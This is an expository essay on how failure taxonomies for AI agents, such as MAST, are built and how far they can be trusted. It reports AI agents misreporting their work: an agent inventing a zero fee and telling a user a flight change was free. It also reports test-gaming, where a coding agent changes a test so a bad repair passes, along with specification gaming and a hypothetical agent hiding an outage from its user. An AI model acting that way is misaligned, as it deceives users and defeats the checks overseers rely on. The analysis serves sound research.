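# How failure taxonomies in AI safety research are built and whether they hold up

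## What a failure taxonomy is and what it means for one to hold up

A failure taxonomy is a set of named and defined categories for sorting a system's failures. Each category is a failure mode, a recurring way in which the system goes wrong. Engineers have long written failure taxonomies for military equipment, software and computer networks. AI researchers now write them for large language models, especially agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. The best-known recent example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025, which has 14 failure modes in three groups. Researchers count how often each mode occurs, and developers use the counts to choose repairs, so unsound categories can lead developers to choose the wrong ones.

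### One failure, filed four ways

In an invented case, a user asks an AI agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday, but only if the airline's change fee is under $50. The agent opens the booking and finds a seat on Wednesday. It calls the airline's fee-lookup tool, which returns an empty field because the fee service is down. The agent writes in its notes that no fee applies, confirms the change and tells the user the move was free, but the airline charges $180.

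A trace is the full record of what an AI system wrote, did and received during one task. Several different labels would be true of the failure in this trace. A researcher could label it by visible behaviour, as "fabricated information", because the agent stated a fee it had never found, or by cause, as treating missing data as zero. A developer deciding what to repair might file it under the fee tool, which should return an error message during an outage, or under the payment step, which should not run without a fee. A consumer regulator would file it by harm, as a financial loss.

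The distinction goes back at least to the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard for American military equipment that separately defines the failure mode (how the failure is observed), the failure cause, the failure effect and the corrective action. These correspond to behaviour, cause, harm and repair, but only roughly, because the standard's definition of a failure mode also includes the impact on the equipment's operation.

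The four bases need different evidence. An annotator can usually see behaviour directly in the trace, but has to infer cause, because similar symptoms can have different origins. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of a failed tool call, which may come from a wrong argument written by the agent, an outside service being down, or a malformed reply that the agent did not check. Its taxonomy therefore records separately where in the workflow a failure occurred, which capability it involved, its mechanism, and who or what was mainly responsible. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates fault types, symptoms and root causes, and links them to components of the agent, such as its memory or tool interfaces.

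*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), which deals with software at IBM, gives a practical argument for classifying defects by their repair. A programmer who has just fixed a defect knows what the fix was, but can only give an opinion about the stage of development at which the defect arose. If the fix took a few lines to set a starting value, the defect is an "assignment" defect; if it needed a formal design change, it is a "function" defect. The drawback is that a defect can't be labeled until someone has repaired it or guessed what the repair will be. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents before any repair takes place, grouping root causes so that each failure goes to the right team: infrastructure engineers, the engineers responsible for the model, or the developers who wrote the instructions connecting the two.

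Harm often doesn't appear in the trace. The agent's record of the flight change may not show the $180 charge, which might appear on the user's bank statement days later.

### Failures, incidents and codebooks

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure, for computing systems in general, as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. It distinguishes a failure from an error, the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and from a fault, the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. In the flight case, the empty field is a fault, the note that no fee applies is an error, and the unwanted purchase is the failure. If the agent had looked up the fee again before paying, the error would not have led to a failure.

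Identifying a deviation requires a standard of correctness, and people can disagree about that standard. If the user had never mentioned a fee limit, the agent would have followed its instructions about the booking, but the user might still call a surprise charge of $180 a failure. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", so someone has to judge whether a failure occurred before anyone can classify it.

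An incident is a real-world event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Many failures never become incidents, because they happen in a test or somebody catches them in time. Definitions also differ on whether harm must have occurred. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, while the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm. If the user had spotted the fee and stopped the charge, the flight change could still qualify for the database but would not meet the OECD's definition.

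To sort failures consistently, researchers write a codebook of definitions and decision rules that annotators use to assign categories. An annotator may be a person or a language model. Good rules specify what to look for and where a category stops. For example, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a category for gaps in specialist knowledge, with the rule "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" *AgentRx* (2026) breaks its categories into several yes-or-no questions. Some of these, such as whether the failure was mainly due to a connection problem, serve only to exclude neighbouring categories. That question matters in the flight case because the fee service was down, and an annotator has to decide whether the main problem was the outage or the agent's reading of the empty field.

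### Observed failures and possible risks

A list of failure modes can describe failures that have happened or ones that might. The military standard is for use in engineering design. An analyst goes through a system part by part, asks how each could fail, and ranks the possible failures by severity so that designers can remove the worst early. Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, drew up failure modes for agents in a similar way, using threat modelling. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that approach with its own taxonomy of breakdowns between people and agents, which is based on documented incidents.

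A list of possible risks is useful because it can include a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't show how often failures happen, and some of its entries may never occur. A taxonomy of observed failures lets researchers count them, but only the ones somebody noticed and recorded. Researchers sometimes use one kind of taxonomy for the other's purpose. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories were conceived for risks but are now also used to label incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of past events among the field's open problems.

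### Why researchers build them

The simplest use of a failure taxonomy is to count how often each kind of failure occurs. A success rate gives only the share of tasks an AI system completed, while counts by failure mode show how it failed the rest. These counts also let researchers compare models with similar scores. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) explains that they are appealing because two models can have the same accuracy even if one misunderstands the questions and the other understands them but makes a mistake late in its working. Researchers usually define the modes, have a language model label the transcripts, and report each model's distribution of failures.

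Developers use the categories to choose repairs. If most failed bookings involve missing data, a rule that blocks payment when a field is empty may help more than a better model. Developers can also use the category to design a test, such as running a hundred simulated bookings in which some tool returns an empty field and counting how often the agent buys anyway.

Regulators need categories too, since a reporting duty has to specify what triggers it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the kind of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days otherwise. Putting an incident in the wrong category can therefore lead someone to miss the legal deadline for reporting it.

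These purposes call for different taxonomies. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) argue in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* that nobody can define the "best" or "correct" taxonomy of a field, and that developers should aim for a useful one. The intended use should determine the basis of classification before anyone writes a category. By that reasoning, a harm-based taxonomy does not refute a cause-based one, but an engineer who uses the regulator's harm-based categories may learn little about what to fix.

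### Five tests of a taxonomy

Reliability means that labelling the same failures again gives the same result. Two annotators who read the flight trace separately should choose the same label, such as "fabricated information". Agreeing that the task failed is not enough if they disagree about why.

A category is valid if it captures the thing it is named after. A category called "deception" would fail if it included the flight agent's false report when the agent had simply misread an empty field. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between an explicitly defined concept and the instrument that measures it, such as a set of annotation guidelines. Researchers may define deception badly, or define it well and then write guidelines that pick out something else.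 Checking is hard because an abstract concept has no directly observable, universally accepted set of right labels. Similarly, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) describes the categories researchers choose for failure modes as at best a noisy stand-in for the underlying clusters of failure, which are unobserved.

Coverage is the share of failures in a new setting that fit some category of the taxonomy. If 30 of 100 new booking failures match none of the definitions, coverage is 70 per cent.

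For a taxonomy to transfer to new systems, its definitions should keep their meaning, and annotators should still be able to apply them, when the model, the task or the software around it changes. Having a category for every failure is not enough. The category "clicked the wrong button" may work well for an agent that operates a screen but mean nothing for one that sends commands directly to a database. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, so a good result on one system does not establish that the taxonomy will work on another.

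A category passes the practical test if it helps people fix or predict failures. For example, "treated missing data as zero" passes if one fix prevents most of the failures filed under it, or if a high count of these failures before release predicts more of them afterwards.

A taxonomy can pass one of these tests and fail another. If "deception" is defined as any false statement to a user, annotators with access to the facts may agree almost perfectly, which makes the label reliable, but it is invalid because it counts honest mistakes as lies. A scheme whose only category is "agent error" covers agents' mistakes very well but is no use to a developer trying to fix them. Unreliable labels do limit validity, however, because if two annotators give incompatible labels to the same failure under the same definition, at least one of them is wrong.

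Howard and Longstaff's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998) has a similar checklist. It says categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Repeatability is the same as reliability, and exhaustiveness is close to coverage. The list doesn't include validity as a separate criterion, so a category could be clear, repeatable and widely accepted even if its name misdescribed its contents.

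### One label or several

If categories must be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, every failure must fit exactly one of them. Nickerson and colleagues build this requirement into their formal definition. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, where every object takes exactly one value in each dimension. A failure can therefore have several labels, as long as each belongs to a different dimension. The flight failure could be "fabricated information" on a behaviour dimension and "financial loss" on a harm dimension.

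Categories overlap when one failure fits several of them within a single dimension. The agent both invented a fee and paid without checking, and both are behaviours. Howard and Longstaff met the same problem when classifying attacks on computers. Attackers combine methods, so one attack would fall into several categories even if the listed methods were perfectly distinct. Context can also change the label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies a group of agents' drift from one answer to another as a consensus failure if it makes their agreement unstable, and as a recovery failure if it leads them away from a correction they already had.

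A single-label scheme puts each failure in only one category, so it needs a rule for failures that fit several. Beesetty describes a common kind of rule, in which the classifier tests the categories in a fixed order and stops at the first match. The label can then depend on the order of the categories. The flight case is a fabrication if "fabricated information" comes before "missing check", and a missing check if the order is reversed.

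Multi-label schemes let annotators assign every category that applies. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, human annotators give each failed run one or more failure types. This records more of what happened, but the percentages are easy to misread. Suppose ten failed runs have 15 labels between them, six of which are "missing check". That category accounts for 40 per cent of the labels but appears in 60 per cent of the runs. *UniACE* (2026), another multi-label scheme for agents, reports the share of labels and warns that it is not the proportion of failed runs. Anyone who compares two taxonomies has to find out which figure each one gives.

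A compromise is to record a primary cause and any contributing causes for each failure, as *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows. The percentages for primary causes then add up to 100, and the contributing causes are kept, but somebody still has to decide which cause was primary.

Exhaustiveness is easier to arrange, since any scheme can add a category called "other". AgentRx requires annotators who use its custom category to write down the failure type, which can inform a later revision. Without such descriptions, a large "other" category makes a taxonomy formally exhaustive but hides what it has missed. Widening the named categories until everything fits also makes a taxonomy exhaustive, but the categories then distinguish less between failures. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.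 *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) nonetheless prompts a language model to build a set of categories with no overlap and no important category missing. Howard and Longstaff regarded a taxonomy as an approximation of reality that would fall short on some of their own six criteria, particularly where the records were imprecise.

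## Building categories from records of failure

Researchers who build a taxonomy of observed failures usually begin with traces and no list of categories. Many use grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Glaser and Strauss wanted sociologists to develop theories from their data, rather than deduce a theory first and then collect data to test it. AI researchers mostly borrow the early stages of the method: reading records closely, attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels. Social scientists call this process qualitative coding and the labels codes.

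### From a trace to a category

Suppose a developer splits the flight-booking agent into a lookup agent that gathers facts and a booking agent that makes purchases. In one failed run, the lookup agent writes in its notes, "Fee service returned nothing, retry later," but never retries. Its message to the booking agent mentions only a seat on Wednesday at 9:40. The booking agent writes, "No fee mentioned, so the change is free," and pays.

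A researcher starts with open coding, which means giving each relevant passage a label, or code, close to its wording. Here the codes might be "leaves the missing fee out of the message", "takes silence as zero" and "pays without asking". The researcher also writes memos on doubts and decisions. In one, the researcher might question whether the lookup agent withheld the problem or lost track of it, and point out that the agent's own notes mention the problem.

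The researcher then compares each new passage with the passages already coded, a step that Glaser and Strauss called constant comparison. In a second trace, a hotel agent learns that a room is non-refundable and doesn't tell the agent that pays. The first code fits if the researcher widens it to "leaves out a fact that another agent needs". In a third trace, the hotel agent never looks up the cancellation terms, so it has nothing to pass on. The researcher creates a new code for this failure and limits the first code to cases where the agent had the fact.

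After enough comparisons, the researcher groups the codes. "Leaves out a fact that another agent needs" could become a failure mode called "information withholding", inside a larger group for poor communication. The traces don't determine whether "takes silence as zero" should go in the same group or in one for unsupported assumptions, along with the case of the single agent that invented a fee.

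Researchers choose further data to answer open questions about the categories, a practice known as theoretical sampling. If the lookup agent could withhold the problem only because the two agents communicate by message, the researcher might next study agents that share a notebook. Because the researcher is looking for variety, the resulting counts do not show how common a failure is in general. The work ends at saturation, when further records yield no new categories.

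### How researchers built MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied the method to systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task. They chose five that differed in purpose and organisation. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester, and HyperAgent imitates a software engineering team under a planner. They built the fourth themselves on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with a supervisor directing one specialist agent per app. The fifth, AG2, is a toolkit for building agents, which they ran on mathematics problems.

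Six expert annotators worked through about 150 traces, spending more than 20 hours each. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, for a total of more than two million. Even if the annotators divided the traces among themselves, each would have had to read about five lines a second to finish in 20 hours. They may have spent well over 20 hours each, and much of the text may be program code or repetition, but they can't have studied every line closely. They labeled what they found, wrote memos, compared new labels with old ones, and stopped when no new insights appeared. Then they grouped related labels into a first list of failure modes.

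Three annotators tested that list in rounds. In the first, each independently labelled the same five traces. Their kappa, an agreement score where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.24. They reviewed the five traces together and split, merged, added, deleted and redefined modes until they agreed about every one. Then they labelled five new traces, one from each system, and scored 0.92. They scored 0.84 on another five, using the same definitions. The agreement figure in the paper's abstract, 0.88, is the average of these last two scores.

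Three people independently labeled only those 15 traces. The team used OpenAI's o1 model to label the rest after checking its labels against the human ones, so the paper's shares for each failure mode come largely from a language model.

### What MAST contains

The table lists the 14 modes under the group names from the first version (March 2025) and gives each group's share of all labels in the first and second versions.

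| Group | Failure modes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design failures | disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; being unaware of termination conditions | 37.2% | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | conversation reset; failing to ask for clarification; task derailment; information withholding; ignoring another agent's input; mismatch between reasoning and action | 31.4% | 36.9% |
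| Task verification and termination | premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | 31.4% | 21.3% |

In the first version, the most common modes were disobeying the task specification (15.2 per cent), incorrect verification (13.6 per cent) and step repetition (11.5 per cent). In the middle group, the most common mode was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, at 7.6 per cent. These percentages are shares of labels, not of traces. They are all consistent with a total of 382 labels on 151 traces, or about two and a half per trace. That total would mean 58 labels for disobeying the task specification. If annotators used that label at most once per trace, the mode occurred in 38 per cent of traces.

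One exchange can supply more than one failure label. In an AppWorld trace, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read documentation that said the username was a phone number, but it used the email address anyway, and the login failed. The phone agent never told the supervisor what the documentation said, and the supervisor never asked. Cemri and colleagues describe both withholding the information and not asking for it as failures, although either agent could have saved the task by speaking up.

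Verification raises a bigger difficulty. A perfect checker would have caught every failure, so all 382 labels could have been "incorrect verification" or "no or incomplete verification". The team answered this objection by saying that verification is a last line of defence, and that poor specification, design and communication also contribute to failures. That is a reasonable way to keep the other categories in use, but the size of the verification group then partly reflects a decision about when to attribute a failure to the checker.

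### One group, three names

The first group has had three names. In the second version, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), the same team, shortened "specification and system design failures" to "specification issues". A later abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* keeps the shorter name, but the abstract of the third version, which the team presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses "system design issues". Under all three names, the group's definition has included the same failures: flawed architecture, poor conversation management, unclear task specifications, violated constraints, and roles that the designer defined badly or the agents did not follow.

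The definition therefore mixes mistakes by people who write vague instructions with mistakes by agents that ignore clear ones. In the paper's own example, a user asked for a chess program that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and ChatDev produced one that accepts pairs of coordinates. The user had specified the notation clearly, so calling the failure a "specification issue" wrongly blames the request. Calling it a "system design issue" blames the people who built ChatDev, but the trace doesn't establish that they were at fault, since a better model in the same system might have followed the request.

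Other researchers have read the names as statements about cause. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the second version's "specification issues" and describes MAST as concerned with "design-time failures", including ambiguous prompts. But all 14 modes describe things agents do or fail to do while running, and none is an ambiguous prompt. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, still uses a form of the oldest name and takes the groups to suggest that many failures are breakdowns in system design, coordination or verification.

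A better test of cause is to change the specification or the design and run the system again. The team did this with ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. The original system solved 8 tasks (25 per cent). Clearer role instructions raised this to 11 (34.4 per cent), and a redesigned workflow, in which work continues until one agent confirms that all reviews are satisfied, raised it to 13 (40.6 per cent). Both changes seem to have helped, but 32 tasks are too few to show whether instructions or workflow mattered more, and the system still failed most of the tasks with either change.

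The data changed more than the categories did. The second version covers seven frameworks and more than 200 tasks. The next abstract reports over 1,000 traces and the conference abstract over 1,600. The later data also include Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama alongside GPT-4 and Claude 3. In both abstracts, the taxonomy is still based on 150 traces, so the later traces added counts and comparisons between models but no new failure modes. The verification group's share fell from 31.4 to 21.3 per cent between the first two versions, which shows how much the counts depend on which systems are sampled.

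### What the sample put in and left out

Three of the original five systems write software, and two of those imitate companies. This helps explain why MAST has a failure mode for disobeying a role. In one ChatDev trace, the chief product officer agent made decisions that belonged to the chief executive agent. An annotator would have little use for this mode in a group of identical agents that vote on an answer.

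The agents in these systems also shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the software that directs their work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep private information, and compares its failure modes with MAST's. Two of its five failure modes in finding other agents and delegating work to them, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. Annotators could not have found these two in the original traces, because those agents did not have to discover one another.

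Pan and colleagues saw models repeating text but deliberately excluded this failure because it also happens when a single model works alone. By the same reasoning, they might have excluded disobeying the task specification, which single agents also do. They also chose to leave out efficiency, so a run that reaches the right answer at ten times the necessary cost need not count as a failure.

Cemri and colleagues define failure as not achieving the intended task objectives. Several of the tasks came from established benchmarks, which have their own tests or reference answers. The chess program came from ProgramDev, a set of 32 requests that the team compiled, and deciding whether a program meets such requests takes more judgement. In another ChatDev run, agents discussed a Wordle-like game for seven cycles without improving the original code. The game was playable but had only five simple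 words. The researchers present this as an example of failed collaboration, but a user who wanted a quick demonstration might have been satisfied.

### The same approach with coding agents

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure for the narrower task of repairing code in response to a bug report. They took public results for three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such reports from 12 Python projects. All three tools ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Tools Claude are agents that choose their own next step, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence.

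Two annotators read 50 OpenHands traces and drew up nine provisional categories, which took about 100 person-hours. Four annotators then labelled 150 issues that at least one tool had failed to solve, with two people working independently on each issue. They assigned one or more failure modes, identified the step where the decisive failure emerged, and recorded causes and effects. Annotators could propose changes to the codebook when they found something new, and a senior researcher settled disputes that discussion did not resolve. This stage took 620 person-hours, or roughly four hours per issue. The six people on the MAST team each spent at least 20 hours, and that minimum works out to less than one hour per trace.

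The finished taxonomy has 25 failure modes in nine categories and three phases: finding the faulty code, repairing it, and testing the repair. The modes are much more specific to programming than MAST's. "Evasive repair" means suppressing an error message without fixing the fault behind it. "Validation retreat" means changing a test so that a bad repair passes. An agent did this in one Django issue, arguing that the new test better matched real usage. Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 for both the failure modes and the decisive step.

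Here, a repair counted as a failure if it failed the benchmark's tests. This holds every tool to the same standard, but a taxonomy built only from failed tests leaves out the weaknesses of poor repairs that pass. Agentless solved 13 issues that human programmers had fixed by editing several files, and in 12 of them it edited only one. Liu and colleagues point out that such small repairs may be less general or harder to maintain.

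The two taxonomies also put similar behaviour in different categories. In MAST, an agent that keeps repeating the same work falls under "step repetition", in the group for specification and system design. The nearest mode in the taxonomy for coding agents is "non-progressive iteration", in the testing phase. If the MAST team had put step repetition with verification, that group would have had about 43 per cent of the first version's labels instead of 31, and the specification group would have had 26 per cent instead of 37. A developer reading those figures would probably work on verification first, even though the traces would be the same.

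The choice of phases also affects the comparison between tools. Liu and colleagues find that 51.3 per cent of Agentless's failed issues involve an error in finding the faulty code, while about half of the failed issues for each of the other two tools involve an error in the iterative testing phase. They call these patterns "failure fingerprints". But Agentless has no iterative testing phase, so its fingerprint would show no errors there however well or badly it performed.

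The researchers put the taxonomy to use by giving its definitions to a second agent that reviewed OpenHands's work. The pair solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had previously failed, while a single agent with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved seven. It's hard to say how much the definitions contributed, because a reviewer without them might also have helped. The 108 issues also came from the set the researchers used to build the taxonomy, so the result doesn't show how well the definitions would work on new issues.

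### Finding the step that went wrong

Open coding assumes that a researcher can identify which passage to code. In the two-agent booking, one annotator might mark the lookup agent's failure to retry, another might mark its incomplete message, and a third might mark the payment. They would then build their categories from different passages, even if they agreed about everything that happened.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 traces of agents working on general assistant tasks. Of these, 169 come from a hand-designed system and average 33 steps, while the other 120 come from automatically generated systems and average eight. Three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI independently judged every step. For each step they thought had helped cause the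 failure, they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done.

All three experts marked only 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. When one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague had marked it too was therefore slightly under half.

Yeonjun In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats an early attempt to write code as the mistake, while another accepts that attempt and places the mistake later. Both positions are defensible, and readers can see from the written reasons where they differ. Still, some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. The experts' hours correspond to one pass through the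 traces, so it is unknown how often an expert would have disagreed with their own earlier marks on a second pass.

The instructions probably matter too. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guiding perspective and let them mark as many steps as they liked. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a codebook, asked for the decisive step, and got a kappa of at least 0.72. The two studies used different measures on different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the codebook helped. If it did help, part of the reason may be that annotators learned from it a shared view of what a good repair looks like.

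MAST avoids disagreement over where a failure occurred by labelling whole traces. Two annotators count as agreeing if both select "incorrect verification", even if one has in mind a check at step 12 and the other a check at step 30. These labels are adequate for counting failures across many runs, but less useful to a developer, who has to know which check to repair.

### Whether categories emerge from the data

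Cemri and colleagues write that grounded theory lets failure modes "emerge organically", and that they discovered theirs "without any prior biases". If the traces alone determined the categories, different researchers coding the same traces should produce nearly the same list.

The history of MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, suggests that similar records of failure might yield different categories. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop abstract that appears to describe an earlier stage of the same study, covers five systems and more than 150 tasks. It reports 18 failure modes in four groups, one of which is "organizational breakdowns". A diagram in the first full version shows 15 modes, including "disruptive backtracking" and "inefficient sequential execution", neither of which is among the final 14. The traces seem to have stayed much the same, while the researchers'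 decisions about what to merge, drop and rename changed.

The results also reflect the researchers' interests. The MAST paper compares its failure modes with studies of high-reliability organisations, in which people run dangerous operations with very few accidents. An agent that disobeys its role, for example, violates the strict hierarchy of such organisations. The paper presents these matches as support for the taxonomy. That support is weaker if the researchers already thought of agents as employees when they coded the traces, as the earlier group called "organizational breakdowns" suggests they may have. Similarly, the three phases in the taxonomy for coding agents closely follow the localisation, repair and validation stages that Liu and colleagues use to describe fixed-sequence tools.

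Defenders of grounded theory can reply that the method has always allowed researchers to start with ideas of their own. Glaser and Strauss accepted in 1967 that researchers bring a perspective to their data and need one to notice anything relevant. They opposed forcing data into categories chosen beforehand. Kathy Charmaz, a sociologist who studied with both men, went further in *Constructing Grounded Theory* (2006). She argued that researchers construct categories by interacting with the data and should be open about their role in doing so. On this view, constant comparison is supposed to produce changes like the one from 18 modes to 14, and the memos should explain each change.

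This defence supports a modest version of the claim. The MAST team changed its list after seeing where annotators disagreed, so the list was not fixed in advance. But the defence doesn't justify the phrase "without any prior biases". It also makes the memos important, yet papers on failure taxonomies usually publish the final definitions without the reasons for rejecting others. A direct test would be to give the same traces to a second team that had never seen the first team's list, and compare the results.

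### When to stop reading

Both teams report reaching saturation, but they draw different conclusions from it. Cemri and colleagues do not claim to cover every potential failure pattern. Liu and colleagues needed no categories beyond those in their refined pilot codebook to classify their 150 issues, and they take this as a sign that they have covered "the relevant failure space".

Researchers can reach saturation and still miss rare failures. If a failure mode occurs in one run out of every hundred, the chance that it is absent from 150 randomly chosen runs is 0.99^150, or about 22 per cent. If an agent deletes a customer's database once in every thousand runs, the chance that the sample doesn't include a case is about 86 per cent.

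Liu and colleagues justify their sample size with a 95 per cent confidence level and a five per cent margin of error. Sampling 150 of 329 issues gives a margin closer to six per cent. More importantly, a margin of error applies to an estimated percentage, such as the share of issues with a repair failure, and doesn't measure the chance that a whole category is missing. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent other programming languages or models.

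Glaser and Strauss, however, applied saturation to one category at a time, and expected a researcher to seek out contrasting groups that might extend the category before deciding that more data would add nothing. A random sample from one benchmark, with one model, is arguably a poor test of their idea. The MAST team came closer to their method by choosing systems that differed in organisation and purpose. MAST's 14 modes also held when the team added two more frameworks, which is some evidence that the list was not specific to the first five.

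That evidence would be stronger if the annotators of the later traces had started without the list. People who have a codebook tend to fit whatever they read into its categories, and a language model asked about 14 modes will mostly answer about those 14. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk by letting annotators propose new categories, but stopping to submit a proposal for colleagues to review took more effort than choosing the nearest existing label. Researchers could check whether annotators missed new kinds of failure by having someone who has never seen the codebook code a few dozen of the same traces, then looking for codes that fit none of its definitions.

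## Building categories from theory and earlier lists

Researchers can also write a taxonomy before they read any traces, by working out from a theory how a system might fail or by merging published lists. A taxonomy made this way can include rare failures that a sample of traces would miss, but it may contain categories that no annotator could recognise in a trace. If the earlier lists all left something out, a merged list probably will too.

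### Categories from alignment theory

AI alignment researchers study systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to separate such tricks from welcome surprises, like the move that astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

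In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward is correct. Several goals would have earned it during training, and the system learned one that the designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that still avoids obstacles competently in a new setting but navigates to the wrong place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to other kinds of training and made it stricter. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well. Its behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one.

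Their main example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while collecting penalties that it could observe. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent no longer acted competently.

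Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest scores also favours errors that happen to raise the score. For example, if an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores four points above average will be only two points better on average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system "outside the range where the correlation exists" (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). For example, height helps basketball players, but the very tallest people often have medical conditions that make it hard to play.

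In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so training a model to give longer answers may not make them better. In adversarial Goodhart, someone, possibly the AI system itself, deliberately manipulates the measure.

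These four mechanisms are clear in theory but can be hard to tell apart in data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that causal Goodhart will look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments. It also predicts no adversarial Goodhart, on the view that its 2022 models were not powerful enough for such strategies, but warns that this might not hold for later models.

### One trace, four categories

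Suppose developers trained the flight-booking agent with rewards. As before, the fee lookup returns an empty field, and the agent changes the flight and tells the user the change was free. The trace is the same in every row of this table, but the category changes.

| What is true of the training or the agent | Category |
|---|---|
| Users rated the agent straight after each booking, before any charge appeared, so false reassurance earned high ratings | Specification gaming |
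| The reward penalised every unwanted charge, but no change in training ever cost more than $50, so "make the change" earned as much as "make the change if it is cheap" | Goal misgeneralization |
| The reward was sound, but the agent cannot tell an outage from a fee of zero, even after some tuning | Capability failure |
| The agent recognises the outage and hides it so that the user will not cancel | Deception |

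Deception can also occur with specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, because those two categories describe how the agent came to have its goal, while deception describes how it pursues that goal.

The choice affects which repair developers should try. If users rated the agent too early, developers could delay the rating until the bill arrives. If training lacked expensive changes, they could add some. A repair based on the wrong diagnosis may even make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures, but an agent with the wrong goal would use them to pursue that goal more competently.

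Researchers who knew everything about the training could still disagree about how to classify the second row, because the two definitions use "specification" differently. Shah and colleagues mean the scoring function. Krakovna and colleagues also include the choice of training environment. An environment with no expensive changes is arguably a flawed specification in that broader sense, so the second row could count as specification gaming. Four people worked on both papers, so the ambiguity does not come from rival schools of thought.

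One real case remains undecided because nobody is sure what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model saw few harmful questions in training and learned to give informative answers to everything, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters would have preferred the advice on stealing, the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had been split, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. An annotator could not settle it by reading the complete conversation either.

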